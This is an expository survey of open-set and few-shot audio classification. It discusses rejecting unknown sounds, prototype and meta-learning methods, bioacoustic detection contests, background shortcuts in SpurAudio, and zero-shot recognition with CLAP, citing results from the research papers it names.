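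### Unknown sounds with and without training examples

Researchers call a class a *known unknown* if the training data includes examples of it marked as sounds to reject. An *unknown unknown* has no examples in the training data. If a bark detector is trained to reject doorbells but has no fox calls in its training data, doorbells are a known unknown and fox calls are an unknown unknown.

*An Open-Set Recognition and Few-Shot Learning Dataset for Audio Event Classification* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Perez-Castanos and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 1,360 four-second clips, 40 in each of 34 classes. Twenty-four of the classes are particular alarms and doorbells that a home system should recognise. The other ten are household and everyday sounds that it should reject, such as coughs, footsteps, music and slamming doors.

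They put a small network on top of a frozen encoder, either OpenL3 or YAMNet, and gave it one sigmoid output per alarm. For the sounds to reject, they trained every output towards zero. In use, the system reported a clip as unwanted if no output exceeded 0.5. These are the results with four training examples per class:

| Sounds to reject in training | Encoder | Alarms labelled correctly | Never-sampled sounds rejected |
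|---|---|---|---|
| None | OpenL3 | 94.8% | 26.1% |
| None | YAMNet | 92.0% | 36.5% |
| Five classes | OpenL3 | 94.3% | 79.4% |
| Five classes | YAMNet | 91.0% | 87.4% |

Training on five of the unwanted classes made the systems much better at rejecting the other five and hardly changed the results for the alarms. When the training data included all ten unwanted classes, the systems rejected over 99% of new clips from them, but this result applies only to known unknowns.

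Adding examples of only the alarms made rejection worse. As the number of examples per alarm rose from one to four, the OpenL3 system's accuracy on alarms rose from 60.1% to 94.8%, but the share of never-sampled sounds it rejected fell from 39.6% to 26.1%. The network presumably became more confident about every sound, including coughs. The earlier experiment with pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks had a similar result.

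Training on unwanted sounds can make a classifier worse when there are very few examples of the wanted ones. With one example per class and all ten unwanted classes in training, the system using the OpenL3 encoder labelled 13.8% of alarms correctly, compared with 64.4% using the YAMNet encoder.

Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues describe the difficulty of each test by its *openness*, which is 1 − √(2*T* / (*T* + *U*)), where *T* is the number of classes in training and *U* the number in the test. With 24 classes in training and 34 in the test, openness is 0.09. With three alarms in training and 13 classes in the test, it is 0.39. Openness depends only on the number of classes, not on how similar they sound. At the same openness of 0.39 and with four examples per alarm, the OpenL3 system rejected 34.3% of unwanted sounds with one set of three alarms and 1.7% with another. With the second set,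 it labelled every alarm correctly, so its weighted accuracy was 50.9% even though it accepted nearly every unwanted sound.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which a network trained to reject cups and skyscrapers still did poorly on hamsters. This is probably because hamsters resemble porcupines, a known class, whereas coughs and footsteps sound little like any alarm. Examples of footsteps can therefore teach a network to tell alarms from other household sounds in general. They would be less useful for rejecting an unfamiliar alarm, such as a neighbour's doorbell, and the tests never covered this case.

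Training examples of unknown sounds helped much less in programs that classified places. In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' tests, adding them lowered weighted accuracy at the 0.7 threshold from 61.0% to 57.6%. The fifth-placed team in the 2019 contest treated "unknown" as an extra label, and its classifier identified only 35.8% of clips from new places as unknown. The reason may be that an unfamiliar street or station sounds more like the known places than a cough sounds like a doorbell.

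### Easy and hard unknowns

Because similarity matters so much, testers should report results separately for unknown sounds that are close to the known classes and those that are far from them. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation* does this for ships. It leaves out one of four ship types at a time, such as tugs, as the near unknown and uses background noise as the far unknown.

*Classifying birdsong in environments with everchanging sounds* (Piccone, 2022) describes a study of long-term field recordings in which Mallory Morgan and Jonas Braasch tested two sets of unknown sounds. One set contained several distinct kinds of sound that the network had not been trained on, and the other contained a mixture of sounds too rare or too faint to classify. The program flagged a clip for a person to check when the network's certainty fell below a threshold.

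Methods that worked well on one set did much worse on the other. Piccone's article does not explain why, but the two sets may require different ways of detecting novelty. A clear new call could have an embedding far from those of known calls, while a faint call may look much like ordinary background noise. An ecologist who tests a method only on distinct new species could therefore choose one that misses faint and rare calls.

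Rejecting unknown sounds is much easier when the known sounds don't vary. *Turning music identification into a neural forward pass* (2026) tests a network that recognises 1,000 particular music tracks. The system splits a query into six one-second pieces, predicts a track from each, and accepts the most common prediction only if enough pieces agree. In a test that included tracks from outside its collection, it found 95.2% of the tracks it should have, and 97.5% of its identifications were right. Each query was a clean excerpt of an exact recording. Barks differ from one another, so a bark detector has to accept some variation and may also accept a similar sound, such as a fox's call.

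### Overlapping sounds

If a dog barks while a theremin plays, a classifier trained on barks but not theremins can still give "bark" a high score. A threshold on the top score can therefore miss the theremin, so the classifier needs to be able to report "bark" and "unknown" at the same time.

Sridhar and Cartwright tested this with their artificial soundscapes. Each system had to detect whether a one-second clip contained at least one unknown sound. One system first tried to separate the clip into its individual sounds and then checked each of them. Another received the original sounds before mixing, as if the separation had been perfect.

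| System | Unknown detection, accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores the whole mixture | 57.4% |
| Separates the sounds first | 54.3% |
| Receives perfectly separated sounds, each with its correct label in training | 61.1% |

These figures come from using a threshold on the top score. OpenMax gave practically the same result, 61.2%, with the perfectly separated sounds. Sridhar and Cartwright also gave the systems the number of sounds in each clip, which a real program would have to estimate.

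Even 61% may not be much better than always giving the same answer. About 40% of the classes were unknown, so if all classes were equally common, 40% of clips with one sound and 64% of clips with two would contain an unknown sound. Sridhar and Cartwright do not report the actual share of clips that did.

Separating the sounds made detection slightly worse, probably because imperfect separation distorted the sounds the classifier received. But even perfect separation improved detection by less than four points, so overlap was not the main problem. The same system's mean average precision on the known classes was only 0.59, and Sridhar and Cartwright conclude that better embeddings are also needed.

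Newer systems are also designed to mark when each unknown sound starts and stops. *Towards Open World Sound Event Detection* (Pham, Le and Le, 2026) presents a network with 18 slots, each of which can propose one sound. Each slot outputs a start and end time, a score for each label, and a separate score for whether it contains any sound event. This last score depends on how close the slot's internal numbers are to those of slots that matched real events in training. The network can therefore detect a sound event without identifying it.

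Pham and colleagues built on a method that, when it found a known sound, often reported an unknown one as well. The method matched each labelled bark to a single slot during training and treated other slots covering the same bark as background or unknown. These slots resembled the matched one, so they got high event scores and the program reported them as unknown sounds. Pham and colleagues changed the training so that several slots could count as correct for one bark. They also penalised unmatched slots for being too similar to each other, and separated the features used to detect an event from those used to name it.

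The tests used URBAN-SED, a set of artificial city soundscapes, and the household recordings in DESED. In both, the network started with a few known classes and then learned more.

| Test | Known classes | Unknown sounds found, earlier method | Unknown sounds found, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| URBAN-SED, first stage | 3 | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| URBAN-SED, second stage | 6 | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| DESED, first stage | 4 | 15.5% | 18.3% |
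| DESED, second stage | 7 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

So the best system missed at least two thirds of the unknown sounds in every test. Some of these misses may be timing errors, because a detection counts only if its times are close enough to the correct ones. Timing is hard for known sounds too. In the first stage on URBAN-SED, the network's F1 score for known sounds was only 48.4%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the network's detections that were right and the share of real sounds it found.

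Pham and colleagues also left false alarms out of their figures for unknown sounds, because the recordings may contain unlabelled sounds, and a correct detection of one would look like an error. They measured only the share of unknown sounds found, which a program can raise by reporting more sounds. When they increased the number of slots from 18 to 30, the share found in the first stage on URBAN-SED rose from 28.6% to 36.2%, while the F1 score for known sounds fell by two points. These figures don't show how many of the extra reports were false.

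Werning and Haeb-Umbach (2026), in *Audio Diarization*, propose first marking the start and end of every sound without naming it. They adapted a system that marks when each person speaks in a conversation, and report that it performs about as well as a closed-set detector while also finding new kinds of sound. A second program would then compare each marked sound with the known classes, but it would still need a rule for deciding when none is close enough.

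## Teaching a network a new sound from a few recordings

When a detector reports the fox in the courtyard as unknown, its owner may want to add "fox" as a label. Five recordings of foxes are far too few to train a network from scratch. *Few-shot classification* means recognising new classes from a handful of labelled examples each. It usually starts from an encoder already trained on many other sounds, so the five recordings are needed only to locate fox sounds in its embedding space.

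### Prototypes

The labelled examples of the new classes form the *support set*, and each recording the network must then classify is a *query*. An *N-way, K-shot* test has N new classes with K examples each. For example, a test with five recordings each of foxes, owls and hedgehogs is three-way and five-shot. Its support set has 15 recordings, and random guessing is right a third of the time.

The simplest method averages the embeddings of each class's examples to get one point, the class's *prototype*, and gives a query the label of the nearest prototype. Wolters, Daw and colleagues (2021), in *Proposal-based Few-shot Sound Event Detection for Speech and Environmental Sounds with Perceivers*, write the method as two formulas. If f(x) is the embedding of recording x, the prototype of class k is

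cₖ = (f(x₁) + … + f(x_K)) / K

and the probability that query q belongs to class k is

exp(−d(f(q), cₖ)) divided by the sum of exp(−d(f(q), cⱼ)) over all N classes,

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance. This is softmax again, with negative distances as the raw scores.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, with the fox prototype at (3, 0) and the owl prototype at (0, 3). A fox call has the embedding (2, 1). Wind in the background of the same call might move its embedding to (0.5, 2.5).

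| Query | Distance to fox | Distance to owl | Probability of fox | Probability of owl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 80% | 20% |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 0.71 | 6% | 94% |

The classifier gets the second query wrong, and it is more confident in that answer than in its right answer to the first.

Like any softmax classifier, this one must choose a class from its list. Wolters and colleagues added an extra score for "no event", which the network learns in training and which is highest when no prototype is close enough. They tested it with ESC-50, using 30 classes for training and ten others for the test, and placed the sounds in 30-second clips of background noise. The network had to find each sound and choose among five new classes. Its F1 score was 0.575 with five examples per class and 0.670 with ten. A simpler network that classified fixed windows, without first proposing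 where each sound began and ended, scored 0.375 and 0.416. Locating a new sound in a long recording is therefore a large part of the difficulty, and tests on clips already cut to the sound don't measure it.

### Retraining on the examples

Computing a prototype takes one average and leaves the encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the network further on the support set, so it can learn details that help identify foxes but that it didn't learn in its original training. But any five recordings also share accidental features, and the network can easily fit those.

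In *Few-shot learning of new sound classes for target sound extraction*, Delcroix, Bennasar Vázquez and colleagues (2021) compared averaging with retraining on a related task, extracting one sound from a mixture of three. Their network receives 256 numbers that describe the sound to extract. For a new class, they set these numbers to the average of the examples' embeddings, then tried retraining the numbers while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The table shows how much each method improved the extracted sound, in decibels.

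| Examples per class | Average only | Retrained from the average | Retrained from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 5.1 |

Starting from the average, retraining improved the result by less than a decibel, and it did much worse without that starting point. Most of the benefit came from averaging, at least when retraining could change only 256 numbers.

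*Meta-learning* prepares a network for fine-tuning before the new sounds arrive. The best-known method, MAML, trains on many small practice tasks made from known classes, each with its own support set and queries:

1. Start from the current weights, θ.
2. Take a few training steps on the support set. One step gives θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on the support set and α is the step size.
3. Measure the error of the adjusted weights θ′ on the queries.
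4. Change the starting weights θ to reduce that error.

After many tasks, θ should be a good starting point for learning any similar class in a few steps. Engineers often train the encoders for prototype methods on practice tasks too. When the fox recordings arrive, a prototype method only averages the encoder's outputs for them, whereas MAML adjusts the network's weights.

### Finding an animal's calls from five examples

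Biologists who record animals for weeks need to find every call of one species without listening to the whole recording. DCASE's *Few-shot Bioacoustic Event Detection* turned this into a contest. The organisers mark the first five calls of a mammal or bird in a field recording, and a program has to find the rest. The contest uses an F1 score, and a detection counts only if its timing is right.

The best entry scored 60% in 2022, 63.8% in 2023 and 65.2% in 2024. The organisers' simplest baseline, which looks for close matches to the five examples, scored 14.9% in both 2023 and 2024, so the evaluation recordings were probably the same in those two years. The best score rose by only about 1.4 points between them. The organisers' prototype baseline rose from 2.9% to 41.6%, so a prototype method's results seem to depend heavily on its implementation.

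The 2023 winners, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Frame-Level Learning for Few-Shot Sound Event Detection*, fine-tuned a small network separately for each recording. They first trained it on 14 hours of audio with about 20 kinds of animal sound. For a new recording, they then took these steps:

1. Average the embeddings of the five calls, and find the parts of the recording least similar to that average. Treat these parts as extra examples of background.
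2. Paste the calls into different stretches of background to create varied training clips.
3. Train the network to decide, for every short slice of sound, whether it belongs to a call.
4. Use the network's own answers on the rest of the recording as new training labels, and repeat.

For some animals, the five calls together last only 50 milliseconds, while the background lasts 20 seconds, so a network can do well in training by ignoring the calls. Zou and colleagues repeated the calls in the training data to prevent this. They also noticed that the five examples were usually clear while later calls were often distant or noisy, so they randomly varied the loudness of the training clips. They report that this added three to five points on recordings not used in development, compared with less than one on the development data.

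Several losing entries scored far higher on the development recordings than in the final test. One fell from 81.5% to 27.1% and another from 62.6% to 16.0%, while the winner fell from 77.3% to 63.8%. The programs received five examples of the new animal each time, so a method that works well on one set of species may still fail on another with the same number of examples.

The 2024 test used eight collections of recordings, and DCASE gives a score for each.

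| 2024 entry | Overall | Worst collection | Best collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: small network, fine-tuned | 65.2% | 41.2% | 93.1% |
| Spectrogram comparison, no training data | 46.9% | 16.6% | 92.5% |
| Prototypes from AVES, a large pretrained encoder | 42.0% | 18.1% | 68.4% |
| Prototype baseline | 41.6% | 26.3% | 68.3% |
| Template-matching baseline | 14.9% | 7.2% | 44.2% |
| Large network given the examples as a prompt | 8.1% | 2.2% | 56.7% |

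The overall score behaves roughly like a harmonic mean of the eight collection scores, so one or two failures pull it down sharply. The entry in the last row averaged 32% over the collections but scored under 4% on two of them. This scoring suits a biologist who needs a method that works on any animal, but it hides that some methods are excellent for particular species. The entry in the second row used no training recordings. It found the frequency range of the five calls and compared that range across the recording. On one collection it scored 92.5%, against the winner's 64.1%.

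A large encoder did not help much here. The winning network had about 359,000 weights, compared with about 90 million in AVES. Valentin Bordoux, who entered the AVES system, reported no improvement from fine-tuning it on the five calls.

### Encoders trained on thousands of species

Newer encoders were trained on far more kinds of animal. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional encoder at Google DeepMind on 1.5 million recordings with 14,795 labels, of which 14,597 are species, mostly birds. The encoder turns five seconds of sound into 1,536 numbers. It is meant to stay frozen while users train only a linear classifier on those numbers, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

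Whales are a hard test for Perch 2.0 because its training data had at most a few dozen recordings of whales and dolphins, mostly made on phones above the water. In *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks*, Burns, Harrell and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on up to 32 randomly chosen clips per class and tested it on the remaining clips. They repeated this five times. The table gives the AUROC with 16 examples per class.

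| Encoder | Trained mainly on | Humpback or killer whale | Which killer whale population | Reef sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perch 2.0 | Birds and other land animals | 0.989 | 0.945 | 0.981 |
| BirdNET 2.3 | Birds and frogs | 0.991 | 0.933 | 0.974 |
| Perch 1.0 | Birds | 0.981 | 0.931 | 0.970 |
| Google's whale model | Whales | 0.954 | 0.821 | 0.855 |

Three encoders trained mainly on land animals scored higher than one trained on whales. Reducing the number of examples from 16 to eight lowered Perch 2.0's score by less than 0.03 on each of these tasks.

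The whale model already has labels for humpbacks and killer whales, but its own scores for those labels gave an AUROC of only 0.612 when Burns and colleagues tested them. A new output layer trained on 16 examples of each raised the AUROC to 0.954. The encoder's output evidently contained the information needed to tell the whales apart, but the old output layer did not use it well on these recordings. Burns and colleagues suspect that the old layer had overfitted to a particular microphone. A few local examples can therefore be worth collecting even for a sound that a classifier already has a label for.

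These results have two weaknesses. Perch 2.0 was chosen from candidate versions using the same tasks, so its small lead over BirdNET may come from that choice. And because the clips were selected at random, training and test clips can come from the same recording or hydrophone. Several organisations supplied the killer whale recordings, using different equipment. If one of them recorded mostly one population, a classifier could identify that population partly by the sound of the hydrophone.

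Perch succeeded with label training, but Ash found that label training made an encoder worse at grouping new kinds of sound. The number of labels probably explains much of the difference, because Ash used only 34 broad ones. Van Merriënboer and colleagues tested this by training encoders on the bird archive Xeno-Canto several times, merging the species into broader groups each time. They then used each frozen encoder for other classification tasks, including some involving dogs, bats and everyday sounds.

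| Labels in training | Average accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| 10,906 | 83.7% |
| 2,398 | 82.0% |
| 249 | 76.1% |
| 41 | 60.8% |

As with Ash's narrower sound events, a longer list of labels probably forces the network to keep more detail, and some of that detail is useful for other animals. Burns and colleagues suggest that the transfer also works because birds and many other animals produce sound by a similar physical mechanism. If that matters, the transfer may not work as well for sounds such as machinery.

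### Swapped backgrounds in SpurAudio

If all five fox recordings come from one windy garden, their prototype represents wind as well as foxes. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, May 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much few-shot methods rely on this kind of shortcut.

Each mixture combines a target sound with an unrelated background, using clips from five public collections, including ESC-50. Each of the 38 target classes has four backgrounds. Pig sounds, for example, are mixed with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. The background is always 8 decibels quieter than the target, which is typical of noisy everyday places. Annotators removed mixtures in which the background was inaudible, drowned out the target or contained some other sound, leaving 16,378 of 50,116.

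Eight classes appear only in the test: crackling fire, crows, chainsaws, coughing, sneezing, blenders, phones and pigs. Each test task uses five of them, with one or five examples and ten queries per class. In the *matched* condition, the examples and queries of a class share the same set of backgrounds. In the *swapped* condition, the queries have the same target sounds, but their backgrounds no longer indicate the right class and may have accompanied another class in the examples.

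Abu Ayoub and colleagues ran these tasks on several large frozen encoders. Besides CLAP, they included AST, which learned from labelled recordings; AudioMAE, which first learned to fill in hidden parts of spectrograms; and Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound and has seven billion weights. The table shows accuracy with five examples per class, first with matched and then with swapped backgrounds.

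| Method | CLAP | AST | AudioMAE | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 95.3% → 87.0% | 95.9% → 87.4% | 93.1% → 80.0% | 94.7% → 85.0% |
| Baseline++ | 95.3% → 86.6% | 96.4% → 87.3% | 94.4% → 82.1% | 94.9% → 84.5% |
| Label propagation | 97.4% → 95.7% | 97.6% → 95.1% | 97.5% → 95.1% | 98.2% → 96.7% |

With CLAP and prototypes, swapping the backgrounds raised the share of wrong answers from 4.7% to 13.0%. A larger encoder did not help, since Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell more than CLAP's.

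The background is equally loud in both conditions, so the loss must come from the change of background, not from the target being harder to hear. In a harder version of the test, the researchers gave the test classes nearly the same backgrounds, so that a query's background pointed to the wrong class more often, and accuracy fell further. The methods did better on queries with no background than on swapped queries but worse than on matched ones, which suggests that a familiar background had been helping them. Part of the gap between clean and matched queries may arise because a clean query differs from the noisy examples.

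The researchers also trained smaller networks on 25 of the other classes, which allows a comparison with fine-tuning and meta-learning. These results are for a four-layer network with five examples per class.

| Method | Matched | Swapped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned output layer | 75.8% | 63.1% | 12.7 points |
| Prototypes | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 points |
| MAML | 69.1% | 64.9% | 4.2 points |
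| DN4, which compares small pieces of each clip | 80.6% | 72.6% | 7.9 points |

MAML's accuracy fell the least when backgrounds were swapped, but mainly because it was less accurate with matched backgrounds. With swapped backgrounds, it beat fine-tuning by less than two points. DN4's accuracy fell more than MAML's but was higher in both conditions, so accuracy with swapped backgrounds is a better guide to choosing a method than the size of the drop. DN4's advantage disappeared with most of the large encoders. With CLAP, it classified 85.9% of swapped queries correctly, slightly fewer than prototypes did.

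### Why more examples can widen the gap

With one example per class, CLAP with prototypes scored 89.0% on matched queries and 85.2% on swapped ones. Five examples raised the matched score by 6.3 points but the swapped score by only 1.8, so the gap grew from 3.8 to 8.3 points. The gap also grew for most other combinations of encoder and method, though it shrank slightly for a few. In tests of three methods with up to ten examples, the gap grew at first and then levelled off.

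Averaging explains some of this. It smooths out the differences between the five pigs but keeps anything the five recordings share, including their backgrounds. The design of the test may also contribute. A single example has only one of its class's four backgrounds, so many matched queries may have a different one. Five examples can cover most of the four, which makes matched queries easier to classify but doesn't help with swapped ones.

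More examples still improved accuracy in both conditions. But the owner of the fox detector would probably gain more from five recordings from five places than from five from one garden, because differing backgrounds partly cancel in the average. SpurAudio doesn't test this comparison directly.

### Do backgrounds change an embedding's length or its direction?

An embedding can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, with a length and a direction. Abu Ayoub and colleagues argue that adding background sound mostly shortens the arrow and barely changes its direction. They argue that methods based on straight-line distance misclassify sounds because of this change in length, and that methods that compare only directions should be less affected.

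The evidence comes from the four-layer network, trained in 15 ways. In the version trained for prototypes, adding a background shortened the average embedding from 83.3 to 58.7. Its cosine similarity to the average clean example of its class, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. The largest fall in similarity in any version was 0.025.

This doesn't establish that shortening causes the errors. The squared distance between a query q and a prototype p is

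|q|² + |p|² − 2q·p

where q·p is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The first term is the same for every prototype, so it can't affect which one is nearest. If the prototypes are equally long, shortening the query never changes its label. The fox call at (2, 1) moves to (1.4, 0.7) when it becomes 30% shorter, and it is still nearer to the fox prototype at (3, 0) than to the owl prototype at (0, 3). Length matters only if the prototypes differ in length. With the owl prototype at (0, 1), the original call would be nearer to fox (1.41 against 2.00) but the shortened one nearer to owl (1.75 against 1.43).

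The measurements also compare clean clips with mixed ones, but the matched and swapped queries are all mixtures, so shortening that affects every mixture equally can't explain why one group does worse. A fall of 0.01 in cosine similarity to the right class may matter if the embedding is almost as similar to another class, and the measurements don't include similarity to other classes.

Baseline++ tests this more directly, because it compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their length. With the four-layer network, swapping backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 6.0 points, compared with 10.8 for prototypes, as the explanation predicts. But its accuracy on swapped queries was still two points below that of prototypes, at 59.2%. With CLAP it lost 8.7 points, slightly more than prototypes did, and it also lost more than prototypes with AST and Qwen2-Audio. So length cannot be the main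 problem for these large encoders. The backgrounds must also change the embeddings' direction, as the wind did when it moved the fox call to (0.5, 2.5).

Abu Ayoub and colleagues accept this for ResNet12, a deeper network in which they say background and target become mixed in the embedding's direction. They still apply the length explanation to the large encoders, but don't report the same measurements for them. Mixing one recording with each of two backgrounds and measuring the angle between the two resulting CLAP embeddings would help check that explanation.

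### Classifying many queries together

Label propagation was the only method in the comparison that kept the loss below three points on all four large encoders, with losses of 1.5 to 2.6 points. It classifies a whole batch of queries together. It links each clip to the most similar clips, passes labels along the links from the support examples to the queries, and uses the result to update the prototypes and links.

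A pig recording with the wrong background may lie closer to the crow prototype than to the pig prototype, but closer still to other pig recordings in the batch. If some of those are easy to label, their label can spread to it. This works whether backgrounds change the length or the direction of the embeddings, so the method's success isn't evidence for the length explanation.

The method needs an encoder that already places sounds of the same kind close together. With four other encoders, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 11.1 points. It fell most with wav2vec 2.0, an encoder designed for speech, where label propagation got only 36.6% of swapped queries right, compared with 39.2% for prototypes.

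It also needs many queries at once, so a detector that has to respond to a single bark can't use it. Each SpurAudio task supplies 50 queries, exactly ten from each class. A biologist with a month of recordings could also supply a large batch, but most of it would contain none of the new classes, and SpurAudio doesn't test that case.

The large encoders had probably been pretrained on all eight test classes, since coughs, phones and chainsaws are common in sound libraries. Abu Ayoub and colleagues note that the pretraining collections cover SpurAudio's classes. These encoders therefore used the five examples to distinguish familiar sounds, which is easier than learning a sound absent from every stage of training. The small networks trained on SpurAudio's other classes are a better guide to that case. With prototypes and swapped backgrounds, they were right 61% to 69% of the time, compared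 with 80% to 87% for the four large encoders, but they were also much smaller and had been trained on far less audio.

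## Recognising a new sound from a written description

Someone who wants to add the label "fox" may have no recording of a fox. *Zero-shot classification* means recognising a class from its name or description, without labelled recordings of it. The usual tool is CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), which places recordings and texts in one embedding space. If the network has learned how sounds match descriptions, it may be able to recognise a fox from the word "fox" alone.

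### How CLAP learns to match sounds with text

CLAP has two encoders. One turns a recording into an embedding, and the other turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Li, Doddipatla and Woodland (2026), in *Text-Prompted CLAP*, describe a version trained on 601,000 recordings with captions. A caption might read "a dog barks while a man laughs". Training takes 512 pairs at a time and repeats these steps:

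1. Compute the embeddings of all the recordings and captions in the batch.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every recording and every caption.
3. For each recording, use softmax to turn its 512 similarities into shares. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the share that goes to the recording's own caption.
4. Do the same for each caption across the 512 recordings, and average all the penalties.

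If a recording has the embedding a and its own caption is tᵢ, the penalty in the third step is

−log [ exp(cos(a, tᵢ)/τ) / (exp(cos(a, t₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(a, t₅₁₂)/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. It starts at 0.07 and is learned during training.

Captions don't come from a fixed list, so this training rewards the audio encoder for keeping any detail that people write down. If some captions mention puppies and others mention large dogs, training rewards the encoder for distinguishing them, which it wouldn't do if both were labelled "dog". It doesn't reward the encoder for keeping details that captions leave out. For each recording, the penalty also counts every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that describes the same sound, such as rain.

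### Labelling a clip by its nearest description

To classify a clip, an engineer writes a phrase for each label, such as "the sound of a dog", and the program picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the clip's. *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) uses a public CLAP network that multiplies each similarity by 18.66 before applying softmax. The table applies this multiplier to invented similarities for a bark and a theremin.

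| Label | Bark: similarity | Bark: probability | Theremin: similarity | Theremin: probability, three labels | Theremin: probability, four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 0.45 | 98.9% | 0.12 | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| Siren | 0.20 | 0.9% | 0.25 | 89.9% | 5.7% |
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Theremin | – | – | 0.40 | – | 93.7% |

With only three labels, the program calls the theremin a siren with 90% probability, because softmax again compares the listed labels only with each other. The raw similarity is 0.25, well below the bark's 0.45, so a threshold on raw similarity might catch the mistake. Setting that threshold involves the same trade-off between missed unknowns and false alarms as any other rejection method.

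Adding "theremin" to the list corrects the answer with one line of text and no training, but someone has to think of theremins first. As Werning and Haeb-Umbach point out, a system that takes text prompts assumes that its user knows what to look for. For example, a resident who doesn't recognise an animal's cry in the courtyard can't type in the animal's name.

### Accuracy depends on the wording and the task

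Zhou and Wang put CLAP's usual accuracy on ESC-50 at 82% to 91%, depending on the version of the network and the wording of the labels. Wording alone can account for much of that range. Their network got 85.2% of clips right with phrases of the form "the sound of a dog", 89.1% when they averaged the embeddings of four phrasings, and 92.0% with "this is a sound of dog". An engineer without labelled recordings can't measure which phrasing is most accurate, but can find the one that gives the most certain answers. On ESC-50, that phrasing was also the most accurate.

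Li, Doddipatla and Woodland compare six versions of CLAP, including three of their own. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the six.

| Test | What the network must name | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 50 everyday sounds | 2% | 89–94% |
| UrbanSound8K | 10 city sounds | 10% | 77–82% |
| VocalSound | 6 vocal sounds, such as coughs | 17% | 75–84% |
| GTZAN | 10 music genres | 10% | 47–70% |
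| CREMA-D | 6 emotions in speech | 17% | 18–35% |

CLAP probably does badly on emotions because captions usually name the source of a sound and seldom mention a speaker's mood. The high scores also need some caution because Li, Doddipatla and Woodland mark some of the figures as not strictly zero-shot, and Lahrichi and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with CLAP's training data may inflate scores on ESC-50.

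Noise also makes recognition worse. *Drift-Augmented Scoring* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLAP lost 12 to 30 points in every configuration tested when the noise was as loud as the sound.

### Using the other clips in a batch

CLAP normally labels each clip on its own. Zhou and Wang's method also uses the other unlabelled clips that arrive with it, which is called *transductive inference*. The program first computes each clip's probabilities from the text labels. It then builds a prototype for each label from sound instead of text. For "bark", it averages the embeddings of all the clips, giving more weight to those more likely to be barks. The program then scores every clip again, combining the clip's similarity to the prototypes with its original text-based probabilities. It goes through this cycle three times.

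Using four phrasings per label raised accuracy from 89.1% to 94.8% on ESC-50, from 73.3% to 81.1% on UrbanSound8K and from 75.3% to 79.8% on VocalSound. Weighting the phrasings automatically raised accuracy on ESC-50 to 96.2%. The calculation took about 15 milliseconds for 2,000 clips on one processor core.

The method needs enough clips of each class in the batch. It helped when there were at least 2.5 clips per class on average, but with 32 clips and 50 classes it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, because many prototypes were based on one clip or none. An uneven mix of classes did less harm, reducing the gain from 4.9 points to 3.1 when the most common class had 20 times as many clips as the rarest.

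Label propagation, which worked so well on SpurAudio, lowered ESC-50 accuracy from 89.1% to 87.5% in batches of 64. SpurAudio supplies ten queries per class, but in a batch of 64 clips from 50 classes, most clips have only about one other clip of their own class to link to.

Every clip in these tests belonged to one of the listed classes. In a month of courtyard recordings, most clips would belong to none of them, and the program would average those clips into whichever prototype they resembled.

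The method also helps little when CLAP can't match the text labels to the sounds. On recordings of ten kinds of place, CLAP was right 11.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and using the batch raised that only to 13.1%. A classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings reached about 41%, so the embeddings held some information about the places that CLAP's matching to text labels missed. They held much more about city sounds, for which such a classifier reached about 87%.

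### Which known sounds help with a new one

CLAP's training captions probably mention most of the sounds in ESC-50, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a kind of sound missing from its training. Dogan, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *On the Role of Training Class Distribution in Zero-Shot Audio Classification*, using 143 AudioSet classes with at least 100 clips each. They trained each model on 20 classes, validated it on five and tested it on five others, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

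VGGish, a frozen encoder, turned each clip into 128 numbers, and Sentence-BERT, also frozen, turned AudioSet's one-sentence description of each class into 768. Dogan and colleagues trained only small layers on top, which mapped both lists into a shared 512-dimensional space. The training penalised these layers whenever a wrong description ranked above the right one.

One experiment varied how closely the training classes resembled the test classes. The researchers sorted the classes into three groups by the similarity of their average embeddings. They drew the test classes from one group, and none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training classes from the same group. With three groups, five proportions and six repetitions, they trained 90 models. Average accuracy was 25% when no training class came from the test group and 39% when all of them did.

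The other experiment, also with 90 models, kept the test classes fixed and varied how much the training classes differed from each other, measured by the average cosine similarity between them. A lower similarity means more variety.

| Average similarity between training classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 (most varied) | 43% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50% |
| 0.9–1.0 (least varied) | 29% |

Accuracy was highest for moderately varied sets, but the most varied sets gave steadier results, with a standard deviation of 7 points, compared with 13 for the least varied.

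Both effects are real, but each accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in accuracy between models. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.374 with resemblance to the test classes and −0.434 with similarity among the training classes. A straight-line correlation is also a poor summary of a relation that rises and then falls.

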